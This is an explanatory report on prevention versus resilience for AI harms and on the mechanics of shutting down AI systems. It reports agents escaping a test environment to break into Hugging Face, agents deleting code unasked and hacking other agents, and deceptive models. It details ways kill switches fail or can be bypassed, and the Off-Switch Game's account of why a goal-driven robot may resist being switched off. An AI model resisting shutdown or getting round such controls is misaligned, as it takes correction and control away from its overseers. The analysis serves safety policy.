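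Baum's other cases are less favourable to resilience. He thinks people could do little to make themselves resilient to a superintelligent AI, one vastly more powerful than humanity, and that lowering the probability of encountering one may be more effective. Here he and advocates of resilience disagree about a matter of fact, namely whether recovery from such a threat is possible.

Risk reduction and resilience can compete in practice, even where they are compatible in theory. Linkov, Florin and Trump report a worry about moral hazard, which is people's tendency to take more risks when they expect to be protected from the consequences. Managers who trust a system to recover from any disruption may expose it to more disruptions. The Japanese nuclear industry had the opposite problem. It was apparently reluctant to stockpile robots because its wish to appear safe discouraged it from preparing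 for an accident. An organisation can guard against both problems, but it has to recognise that spending on one approach, or confidence in it, may weaken the other.

### Where "before" ends and "after" begins

Marchant and Stevens's division between before and after harm already needs an exception for kill switches, which engineers install in advance. Their footnotes blur the division further. In one, on the line between resilience and liability, they accept that court-awarded damages can be a form of resilience when they restore injured people to their earlier position.

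In another footnote, Marchant and Stevens say that putting resilience measures into effect uses most of the resources and doesn't begin until harm occurs. This may be true of emergency relief, but it is doubtful for the redundant systems and stockpiles in their own catalogue, which cost money from the day of purchase. Even in years without a failure, the agency has to maintain its old scheduling program and keep its dispatchers in practice, using money it could have spent on prevention.

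Marchant and Stevens offer a second test in their main text. They say that risk-based approaches try to make harm less likely, while resilience strategies try to make unanticipated harm less severe or shorter once something has gone wrong. The response to Cyclone Fani, which struck the Indian state of Odisha, is hard to classify by either test. Chatterjee, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Resilience Feedback to Assure Critical Societal Functions*, report that about 1.4 million people moved to more than 900 shelters and that there were only about 40 casualties.

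The evacuation came before most of the harm, so judged by its timing it looks like prevention. But it did nothing to stop the cyclone, and it depended on plans and shelters prepared for such an event, which makes it look like resilience. The result of the other test, whether a measure reduces the likelihood or the severity of harm, depends on whose harm the analyst counts. The evacuation made injury less likely for a family near the coast and the disaster less severe for the state as a whole. Under either label, the authorities needed both the forecast and the shelters.

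Chatterjee and colleagues also show why an analyst cannot always finish a risk assessment and then hand it to a resilience planner. They describe an imaginary supply chain with two suppliers and two processing plants. One supplier has good security, so attackers turn to the other. When they disrupt it, the secure supplier's reserves and extra capacity at the second plant keep customers from running short. The planner's choices have changed which attack is likely, how vulnerable the chain is and how much damage follows, all of which the analyst was supposed to estimate beforehand. The example is a sketch without data, and Chatterjee and colleagues say the interaction between risk and resilience is "not a fully solved problem".

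### How NIST places shutdown inside risk management

The most prominent American guidance on AI treats resilience as part of risk management. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. It defines a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can keep functioning and degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. The definition also covers the surroundings in which people use the system.

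The NIST framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. Under "manage", it asks them to have ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. NIST presents this shutdown capability as an ordinary part of treating risk. The "manage" function also covers procedures for monitoring a system after deployment, responding to incidents and recovering from them.

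NIST also asks for procedures to respond to and recover from previously unknown risks. An organisation can therefore follow the framework and still prepare for things its analysts did not foresee. The condition for deactivation also helps, because staff compare what the system is doing with what it is supposed to do and don't need to know the cause before they act.

But treating resilience as part of risk analysis puts it at a disadvantage when money is short. NIST tells organisations to prioritise their documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. A known fault with good records of past failures is easy to document and rank. A fallback for unforeseen failures is harder to justify, because the person asking for it cannot say what will go wrong or how often. NIST's request for procedures against unknown risks prompts organisations to consider such fallbacks but does not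 guarantee funding for them.

### Who pays and who is responsible

Which concept contains the other is largely a matter of definition, but there is substantive disagreement about whether one manager should control the budgets for both. Linkov, Trump and Keisler (2018) argue for separate management in a letter to *Nature* titled *Risk and resilience must be independently managed*. Logan, Aven and colleagues (2022) argue the opposite in *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience*. They say that measures taken before and after an event both affect its consequences and depend heavily on each other, so only integrated management uses resources efficiently.

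The agency can test this with its own numbers. Suppose each lost function-day costs it $40,000, and prevention and the fallback each cost $30,000 a year. On the original estimates, the agency loses two function-days a year and either improvement alone would save one of them, so both look worth buying. But once the agency has one, the other saves only half a function-day, worth $20,000. Two departments judging their improvements separately would buy both, spending $60,000 of the agency's money to save $60,000. A single manager would buy one and save the agency $10,000 more than it spent.

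That supports Logan and colleagues as long as the estimates are right. Suppose the single manager chooses prevention, but unforeseen failures occur once a year instead of the estimated 0.25 times. Prevention still saves one function-day a year, but the fallback she turned down would have saved an additional two, worth $80,000. With two departments and two budgets, the agency would have been $50,000 a year better off.

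A manager who followed Aven and Thekdi might have avoided the mistake. She would have asked how much knowledge lay behind the figure of 0.25, found very little, and perhaps chosen the fallback at the same price. Integrated management can therefore account for unforeseen failures, but it requires someone to consider how weak the knowledge is, even when a more precise-looking number supports the other choice. An organisation that doubts its managers will do this has a reason to reserve some money for recovery, even if one person oversees the whole budget. The doubt is more serious for AI services because their failure records are so short.

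Responsibility is harder to integrate, because the system that fails and the service that depends on it may belong to different organisations. The supplier of the scheduling model can follow NIST's guidance and deactivate a faulty model promptly. Its risk manager may then close the incident, since the model can do no more damage, when the agency's dispatchers have only just begun assigning visits by hand. If the contract doesn't specify who pays for those hours, or how much warning the supplier must give before switching the model off, both sides can have complete risk plans even though neither has agreed to keep the nurses' visits going.

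## Should AI harms be managed mainly by prevention or by recovery?

To manage harms from AI, governments can focus on stopping companies from building or releasing dangerous systems, or on helping hospitals, power grids and other services cope when something goes wrong. Almost everyone in this debate wants some of both. They disagree about which should come first when money and political attention are short, and about how much freedom to use AI people should give up for safety.

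### The case for recovery

In 2017, Marchant and Stevens argued for managing AI through resilience. They reasoned that nobody can list all the harms of a complex new technology in advance, and that working through even a complete list would cost too much. They therefore wanted society to go ahead with the technology, watch for early signs of harm and have measures such as kill switches ready. They compare this to beta software, which developers release knowing that it contains bugs so that users can help find them. They also quote the biologist James Watson, who regretted the 1970s limits on recombinant DNA research because the dangers were only hypothetical.

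Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor adopted this argument in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread slowly because organisations had to rearrange their work to use them. They want AI policy to centre on resilience, and they reject "nonproliferation", their term for limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Such policies include licences for building advanced models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter because their developers publish the numbers that determine the models' behaviour.

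Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for favoring defenses outside the model is that harm usually depends on context the model lacks. A criminal planning a phishing attack might use AI to scan social media profiles, write a persuasive email, and exploit the accounts of people who fall for it. A model that receives only the request for an email cannot tell fraud from marketing. If its developer makes it refuse, honest marketers lose a tool, and the criminal can still split the job into innocent-looking requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons, where they would focus on the materials and equipment an attacker needs to obtain.

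They also doubt that restrictions would hold. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify keeping some products off the market. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to get around. AI has no such bottleneck, because its core techniques are public and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. To delay access for longer than that, a government would have to restrict open models, and perhaps closed ones too. If a country relied mainly on restriction, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could leave it exposed.

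*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures on how quickly AI capabilities spread. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, required an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. These figures are for a fixed level of capability, though. Regulators who restrict only the most capable models at any given time have far fewer developers to watch, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that such rules may remain feasible for longer.

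Their alternative, which they call adaptation, is to take the available AI capabilities as given and try to reduce the resulting harm at three stages. The table uses their examples.

| Stage | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Institutions hand over high-stakes decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the harmful use harder or costlier | Detect intruders early and agree internationally to prosecute them | Limit automation in some government roles until systems prove trustworthy |
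| Defence: keep the use from causing harm | Use AI to find and patch weaknesses | Require human oversight and audit decisions before acting on them |
| Remedy: limit what follows from the harm | Keep backup power, rehearse repairs and compensate victims | Remove the AI system from its role and share reports of failures |

Only the bottom row is recovery in the ordinary sense. The measures in the other two rows take effect before anyone is hurt, as do phishing filters and controls on dangerous materials, so much of what advocates of resilience recommend is prevention. They oppose, or at least want to rely less on, prevention that restricts AI itself. Their position is stronger than the word "recovery" suggests, because they don't have to wait for a disaster to act.

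Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, adds an argument from national self-interest. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable, however good the safety devices, in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack between them. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act on their own, to such systems. Jackson concludes that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, so a country that develops advanced AI second but handles accidents better could end up ahead.

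He illustrates this with a runner-up whose losses from accidents are 5% lower than the leader's. Whether such a small difference matters depends on how large the losses are, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the leader starts five years earlier. If the leader loses 98 a year to accidents, it gains 2 a year and is 10 ahead when the runner-up begins. The runner-up loses only 93.1 a year, gains 6.9 and overtakes the leader in about two years. But if the leader loses only 20 a year, it is 400 ahead when the runner-up begins, and the runner-up closes the gap by just 1 a year, so catching up would take 400 years.

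Jackson's argument is therefore strong only if accidents consume most of what AI produces. He says that resilience matters less when costs are low, and that incidents so far have been fairly modest and have largely affected the people or organisations that caused them. For now, a government would have better reasons to pay for resilience than the hope of overtaking a rival.

### The case for prevention

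None of Jackson's four scenarios reaches human extinction, the outcome that most worries many advocates of prevention. Baum considers three threats, the Venetian plague, superintelligent AI and extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity, and doubts that resilience would help much against the last two. The plague could not work out a way around a quarantine, but an opponent far more powerful than humanity could presumably defeat any preparations for recovery.

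People may still be able to make such an encounter less likely, for instance by not broadcasting their position into space or not building a superintelligent AI before they know how to control it. Baum considers the AI threat more probable than the extraterrestrial one because people are actively working on AI. That is also a reason for hope, since those people can change course.

Baum's conclusion in favor of prevention applies only to an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, not to an agent that escapes from a test and spends a weekend breaking into computers. For uncertain threats in general, he finds risk analysis and resilience about equally suitable.

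Civilisation might not recover from a catastrophe even if some people survive. In *Resilience to global catastrophe* (2018), Baum considers ancient collapses, including that of Egypt about 4,200 years ago, which scholars attribute partly to a struggle over the succession and a failure of the Nile. No earlier civilisation had global networks like today's or a population of more than seven billion, so past collapses are a poor guide to what would follow a modern one. The home-care agency can test its recovery by switching off its scheduling service one Monday and timing how long it takes to recover, but nobody can run such a test on a civilisation.

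This is a serious problem for Wildavsky's idea of becoming safer through trial and error, because somebody has to survive the error and learn from it. Marchant and Stevens accept the point and say the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible.

Harms far smaller than extinction can also be irreversible. Marchant and Stevens describe how hundreds of thousands of workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos, and conclude that prevention would have been far better than compensation. Society learned from the error, but the workers did not get their health back. Because the disease takes decades to appear, even an excellent monitoring programme would have detected the harm only long after the exposure.

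Bernardi and colleagues, who otherwise favour adaptation, worry about a social version of this. If AI disrupted the labour market badly enough to cause mass discontent and political instability, governments would find that harder to handle than early automation. By then, an unemployment scheme that would have worked earlier might not work.

One expert quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* takes the argument furthest. This contributor expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless people change course, and calls for an international ban, arguing that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". The reasoning is the same as in the example of the agency permanently losing its records, where a 0.1% yearly chance outweighed all the ordinary failures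 together. That conclusion depended on the 0.1% figure. The case for a ban similarly depends on how likely extinction is and whether a ban would make it less likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both points.

### How the two sides answer each other

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user and causes immense harm. They call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, no such measurement is likely to settle it.

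They conclude that governments should fund research into misalignment but should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal state owes its citizens a justification for such restrictions that reasonable people cannot reject, and that a forecaster's hunch about extinction doesn't meet this standard.

The asteroid comparison is less helpful than it looks. Astronomers could wait because they knew the possible impact was seven years away, and because observing the asteroid didn't change its path. AI researchers have no such date, and companies keep building more capable systems while the research goes on. It may also be hard to learn some of what researchers most want to know, such as whether people can control a system much more capable than today's, without building one.

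*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and will eventually do things that Narayanan and Kapoor assume it cannot. If so, experience with present systems would be a poor guide to their successors. But Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts of this sort, and a reader who doesn't already accept this one has little reason to reject their view.

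Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, doesn't depend on a timeline. It points out that AI's effects could be gradual at first without AI being a normal technology. But it also says the normal-technology view's policy conclusions may be correct, because it would be dangerous for a country facing an abnormal technology to slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up. People who disagree completely about what AI will become can evidently still agree on resilience.

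Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer to the fear of catastrophe is that when organisations adopt technology, they generally give a system more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

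Testing AI systems before people rely on them protects the public only if failures during testing are visible and contained. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so a failure at a supposedly safe stage harmed an outsider. The breach was visible and people recovered from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it weakens their assumption that a system does little damage before anyone relies on it.

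The breach is also evidence for their view. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. A restriction meant to keep a tool from attackers can also keep it from their victims, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders want to find the same flaws.

Advocates of prevention can reply that even a few months' delay is worth having. Suppose hospitals need nine months to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. If attackers get the model on the first day, the hospitals are exposed for nine months. If a restriction keeps it from attackers for six months while the hospitals use it to repair their systems, the exposure falls to three months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a mild version of this argument, saying that evaluations before release could give defenders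 time to prepare. But if the hospitals do nothing during the six months, the restriction only postpones their nine months of exposure.

One weak point in the case for resilience is that governments may not act, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Resilience needs new laws, public money, cooperation between agencies and early-warning systems, and they call the American government's record on it "underwhelming". Restricting a handful of AI companies is politically easier, because the president can often act alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather repair the ordinary process of policymaking. That may be the better long-term answer, but it offers little this year to a school district with no security staff.

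They also concede that some resilience measures could backfire. Most of their proposals, such as protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known attacks, should help however AI develops. But they also want to promote competition through open models, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously while being ready to change course. A developer can stop publishing open-weight models but may be unable to reverse the effects of earlier releases, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

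### Does the premise of 2017 still hold?

In 2017 Marchant and Stevens called the danger of a superintelligent AI destroying humanity "diffuse and distant". They had little need to discuss other harms from AI, because few people had yet let an AI system act on its own. By 2026 that had changed, and Jackson lists agents that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and hacked other agents within the same firm. In a survey he cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

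Resilience suits these harms rather well, even though they are neither diffuse nor distant. A company can usually restore deleted code from a backup, and there are now real incidents to learn from, the kind of evidence Marchant and Stevens preferred to speculation.

The same incidents also make ordinary preventive rules easier to justify. Agents have repeatedly deleted files that nobody asked them to delete, so a rule requiring them to ask permission first no longer rests on a hypothetical danger. A reviewer of Narayanan and Kapoor's work in the legal journal Jotwell makes the related point that their argument does not extend to laws about the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

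Researchers now disagree about whether catastrophic harm from AI is a distant prospect. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) bases its policy advice on a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Narayanan and Kapoor still regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

Marchant and Stevens's conclusion depends on this dispute more than they acknowledged. They applied precaution to the engineered flu virus because its escape might do irreversible harm, but the worst outcome they mention for AI, the destruction of humanity, is at least as permanent. They can treat the two differently only if the AI catastrophe is much less likely or much further off. Their reasoning therefore supports more precaution for the most advanced AI research if one thinks the catastrophe might happen within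 ten years, but not if one thinks it is as remote as they did.

Their premise therefore still holds for many ordinary failures, but people now dispute it for the gravest harms. Treating all AI as one category no longer makes much sense. A nurse-scheduling service and a system that can break into another company's computers need different treatment, even if both run on the same model.

### Where the disagreement lies

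The dispute is partly about how far anyone can foresee the harm. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, titled her commentary on the July breach *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). A few weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation published *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), which borrows the term "normal accident" from Perrow. The two descriptions are compatible. A careful analyst could have predicted that some agent would one day get out of its test environment, but not which agent or by what route. The general prediction was enough to justify stronger barriers around such tests. Because nobody could predict the route, companies not involved in the testing also needed to be able to detect an intruder and repair the damage.

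The two sides also disagree about which harms and policies can be undone. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but nobody can reverse an extinction, which seems to favour restricting first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments are slow to give up new powers. For example, the American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example partly supports both sides, since the restrictions did harm but were reversible.

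Recovery is harder when damage spreads quickly or the response is slow. Suppose a malicious program starts on one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every hour. A team that stops it after ten hours has about a thousand computers to repair, while a team that takes twenty hours has about a million. If the number doubled every half hour, the team that took ten hours would also have about a million to repair.

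Societies have often been slow to respond to harms. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly, but they recognise that this doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new capability without first reorganising a company. They propose speeding up defences, partly by giving defenders AI tools. That could work for computers, which people can patch remotely overnight, but it is harder to see how a hospital could retrain its staff or a city rebuild a damaged power station that quickly.

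Finally, somebody has to bear the losses while society learns. Jackson deliberately leaves this out of his scenarios, so a country that comes out ahead in them may contain people who received none of the benefits and suffered many of the losses. Short raised the same objection to Wildavsky. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the early internet as a danger that society overcame through better software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. But they add that the transition was painful, that computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and that government action might have reduced it. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk in the same way.

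Restrictions also harm people, though those people are harder to identify. If a developer removes knowledge of virology from a model to hinder terrorists, students and medical researchers lose it as well, and a patient who might have benefited from their work will never know. The people harmed by a cyberattack are easier to find, so a government can at least compensate them, as Bernardi and colleagues suggest. When a hospital loses its records to an attack that used a newly released model, the developer and every other hospital can learn from the attack. But unless someone else shares its losses, the hospital that was attacked has little reason to agree that learning by trial and error was worthwhile.

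## What does it take to switch off an AI system?

Whether people favour prevention or recovery, they usually assume that someone can stop an AI system once it starts doing harm. Factory workers can stop a machine by pressing a red button beside it. AI systems seldom have an equivalent, because what looks to users like one system is usually several programs that different companies run on many computers.

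Suppose the home-care agency replaces its scheduling service with an AI agent that fills in the nurses' calendar, texts them their visits and orders dressings. The agent contains a language model, which receives text and produces more text. A second program, called the harness, sends the model its instructions, stores what has happened so far and turns the model's output into actions such as calendar entries. The agency's software supplier runs the harness on rented servers. A developer owns the model, runs it in data centres in several countries and has thousands of other customers.

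Stopping the model may not stop the agent. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness, the code around it, to the stage and script. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can call another company's. He says a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet. Backup systems cause a similar difficulty. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that financial firms design their software to move to another region when a data centre fails, so closing one data centre might only slow the software down. Resilience planners recommend this redundancy, but it makes a service harder to stop on purpose.

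### Seven places to stop a hosted system

A hosted system runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. People can stop it at seven points, which the table lists roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Stopping point | Who controls it | What else stops | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The supplier or the developer | Nothing | The agent's next request |
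| A user account | The developer | Everything the customer does with the model | The same customer's use of other models |
| The agent's credentials | Whoever runs the services the agent uses | Anyone sharing those credentials | Instructions the agent has already sent |
| One capability | The developer or the supplier | Legitimate uses of that capability | Harm done by other means |
| The model's serving endpoint | The developer or its cloud provider | Every product that relies on the endpoint | The harness, other models and other copies |
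| The computers | The developer or its cloud provider | Every job on those machines | Copies on other machines |
| The data centre | Its operator | Unrelated customers | Other data centres |

Some commercial products already offer the narrower kinds of shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account.

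OpenAI has built a switch called Control Room for its own research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that each job registers and receives an identity number. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before answering a request. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the software refuses further requests. The refusals can take up to 35 seconds to start, because the software stores recent permissions to handle the volume of traffic. An agent that took one action a second could take up to 35 more in that time. The job's code also keeps running after the model stops responding, and it can still do anything that doesn't require the model.

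A developer can block users only as precisely as it can identify them. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not distinguish American users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the home-care agency. The developer sees only the software supplier's account, and if it blocks that account, every other agency using the supplier's product loses its scheduling too.

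Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent use a calendar or a bank account. The agency can cancel them without the developer's help, which is one of the few ways a small customer can stop an agent. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advise giving each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires. If the agent uses a dispatcher's login instead, cancelling that login also locks out the dispatcher.

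An agent may also have started sub-agents, which are helper agents with their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a form of revocation that cancels every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents. Without it, someone may have to find and stop each sub-agent separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised identity may keep its registration and its trusted links to other services even after an operator revokes it. Permanently removing the threat requires deleting the identity everywhere.

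Cancelling credentials doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. After stopping the agent, the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. If the agency's agent has texted forty nurses the wrong addresses, someone has to ring them to correct the mistake.

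A developer can remove a single capability by filtering outputs that look like malware, stopping the model from browsing the web or withdrawing customers' ability to retrain it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists these measures and notes that training a model on human feedback, a common method, steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the ability to give them. Taking away a tool is more dependable. If the agency removes the agent's permission to send texts, the agent can still fill in the calendar, and a dispatcher can check the entries before anyone sets out.

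When a developer closes a model's serving endpoint, the network address where it receives requests, every product that relies on that endpoint loses the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. These early withdrawals were easier because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, few other products depended on either system yet. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have built into their work.

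Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping an AI system in a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy". But cutting the building's power could also stop other customers' services. A-Team Insight lists trading systems, settlement and market data among the financial services at risk. A firm that can isolate one workload avoids this damage, but it must already know where its AI systems run and what depends on them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in August 2026 guidance that Gulf News reports, suggests cutting the network links between agents and the computers running their models, which also leaves the rest of the building working.

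### Slowing down, going back and stopping safely

Operators don't always have to stop a system completely. Throttling limits how much it can do in a given time, such as by capping requests per hour. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises such a cap. Users then build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country, and the company restores the cap for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. An automatic version, which engineers call a circuit breaker, trips when an agent exceeds a spending or activity limit. Throttling is useful against harms that depend on volume, such as mass phishing, but does little about a harm that takes a single action, such as one lethal dose.

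Rollback means returning to an earlier state. A developer can restore the previous version of a model, which would have helped the pharmacy whose prescription reader began missing decimal points after Friday's update. An operator can also reverse changes the system made to files or databases. Neither would have brought back the packets already in the post. The earlier version may also have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues say developers may need to withdraw several versions when they can't tell whether going back would solve the problem.

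O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange a fallback with customers in advance, such as a weaker model or human staff, and to contact safety-critical customers first when they withdraw a model. The fallback must not depend on the endpoint that the developer is closing.

A stop also has to leave the system in a safe state, where it does no harm while it isn't working. A machine that dispenses pills is safe when it is off, but cutting off a self-driving car's driving model at 110 kilometres an hour on a motorway could kill people. The car's safe state is stationary at the roadside, so its kill switch has to start a manoeuvre that gets it there, and the car needs separate software to carry out that manoeuvre after the model has stopped. O'Brien and colleagues name self-driving cars among the uses where removing a model could do significant harm. Less dangerous systems need similar care,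 and TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends designing agents so that operators can reverse a half-finished transaction after a stop.

Designers must also decide what happens when the switch breaks. TechTarget advises putting an agent into a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with its kill switch, and OpenAI designed Control Room to halt model output if Control Room fails. This makes sense for research jobs, where an afternoon's delay does little harm. In a hospital, every fault in the switch would interrupt service, so the better default depends on whether patients would be hurt more by losing the system or by leaving it running without a working switch.

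### Copies beyond the developer's reach

All of these measures work only if somebody who controls the computers or the accounts cooperates. They don't reach copies of an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's endpoint or an account. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions they propose would be "largely unenforceable" for such models.

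Theft has the same result. In another of their scenarios, somebody leaks the weights of one company's model, and users attack the safety filters of a second company's hosted model with it. The second company considers keeping trusted customers connected but fears that attackers would break into their accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone. The leaked model, which made the attacks possible, stays in use.

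A developer could in principle build a remote switch into software that runs on a customer's own machine. Mondaq points out that this requires remote access to the machine, and that the user can disable the switch. The developer would also have to find many machines. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI now runs on phones, laptops and physical networks as well as in data centres.

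### Chips that need a licence

The largest models need specialised chips, which are easier to track than files. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed using this fact in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report recommends putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The module would block any chip that lacked a required licence.

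This would add a way to stop an AI system without relying on the developer or whoever holds the weights. A thief running a stolen model on licensed chips could lose the use of the chips but would still have the model file. CNAS mainly had export controls in mind, since a regulator could refuse to renew the licences of smuggled chips, but it also suggests using the mechanism to enforce later rules or treaties on AI.

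Using the licence to block a chip would stop everything running on it, whichever model caused the trouble. If licences last 30 days and the regulator can only refuse to renew them, a dangerous system could run for up to 30 more days. Daily renewal would allow a faster shutdown, but a fault in the renewal service could then shut down law-abiding data centres within a day.

Much of the technology exists. Apple uses a similar mechanism to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and some companies already sell hardware with operating licences. But CNAS says commercial versions generally aren't built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against tampering, possibly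 by states, as an open challenge.

Only a few allied countries would have to agree, because they contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips. They would also need a register of who owns the chips and, in some cases, inspections. Chips already in use are harder to deal with. CNAS suggests software updates as a weaker early version for exported chips, but its proposal targets data centres and would not affect most models on laptops and phones.

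### Does a system have reason to allow it?

Switching off an AI system is harder if the system interferes with the switch. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. If it chooses whatever action best achieves its goal, it may therefore have reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses game theory to work out when such a robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

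The robot in the game is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose a robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a human and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. A faultless human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth more because her decision gives the robot information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it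 being bad.

People make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the probability that the human decides wrongly, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Then:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 - *e*) - 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 - 10*e*

This exceeds 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the human does no better than chance, *e* is 0.5, deferring is worth 1 and the robot does better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and found the same trade-off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues later worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes.

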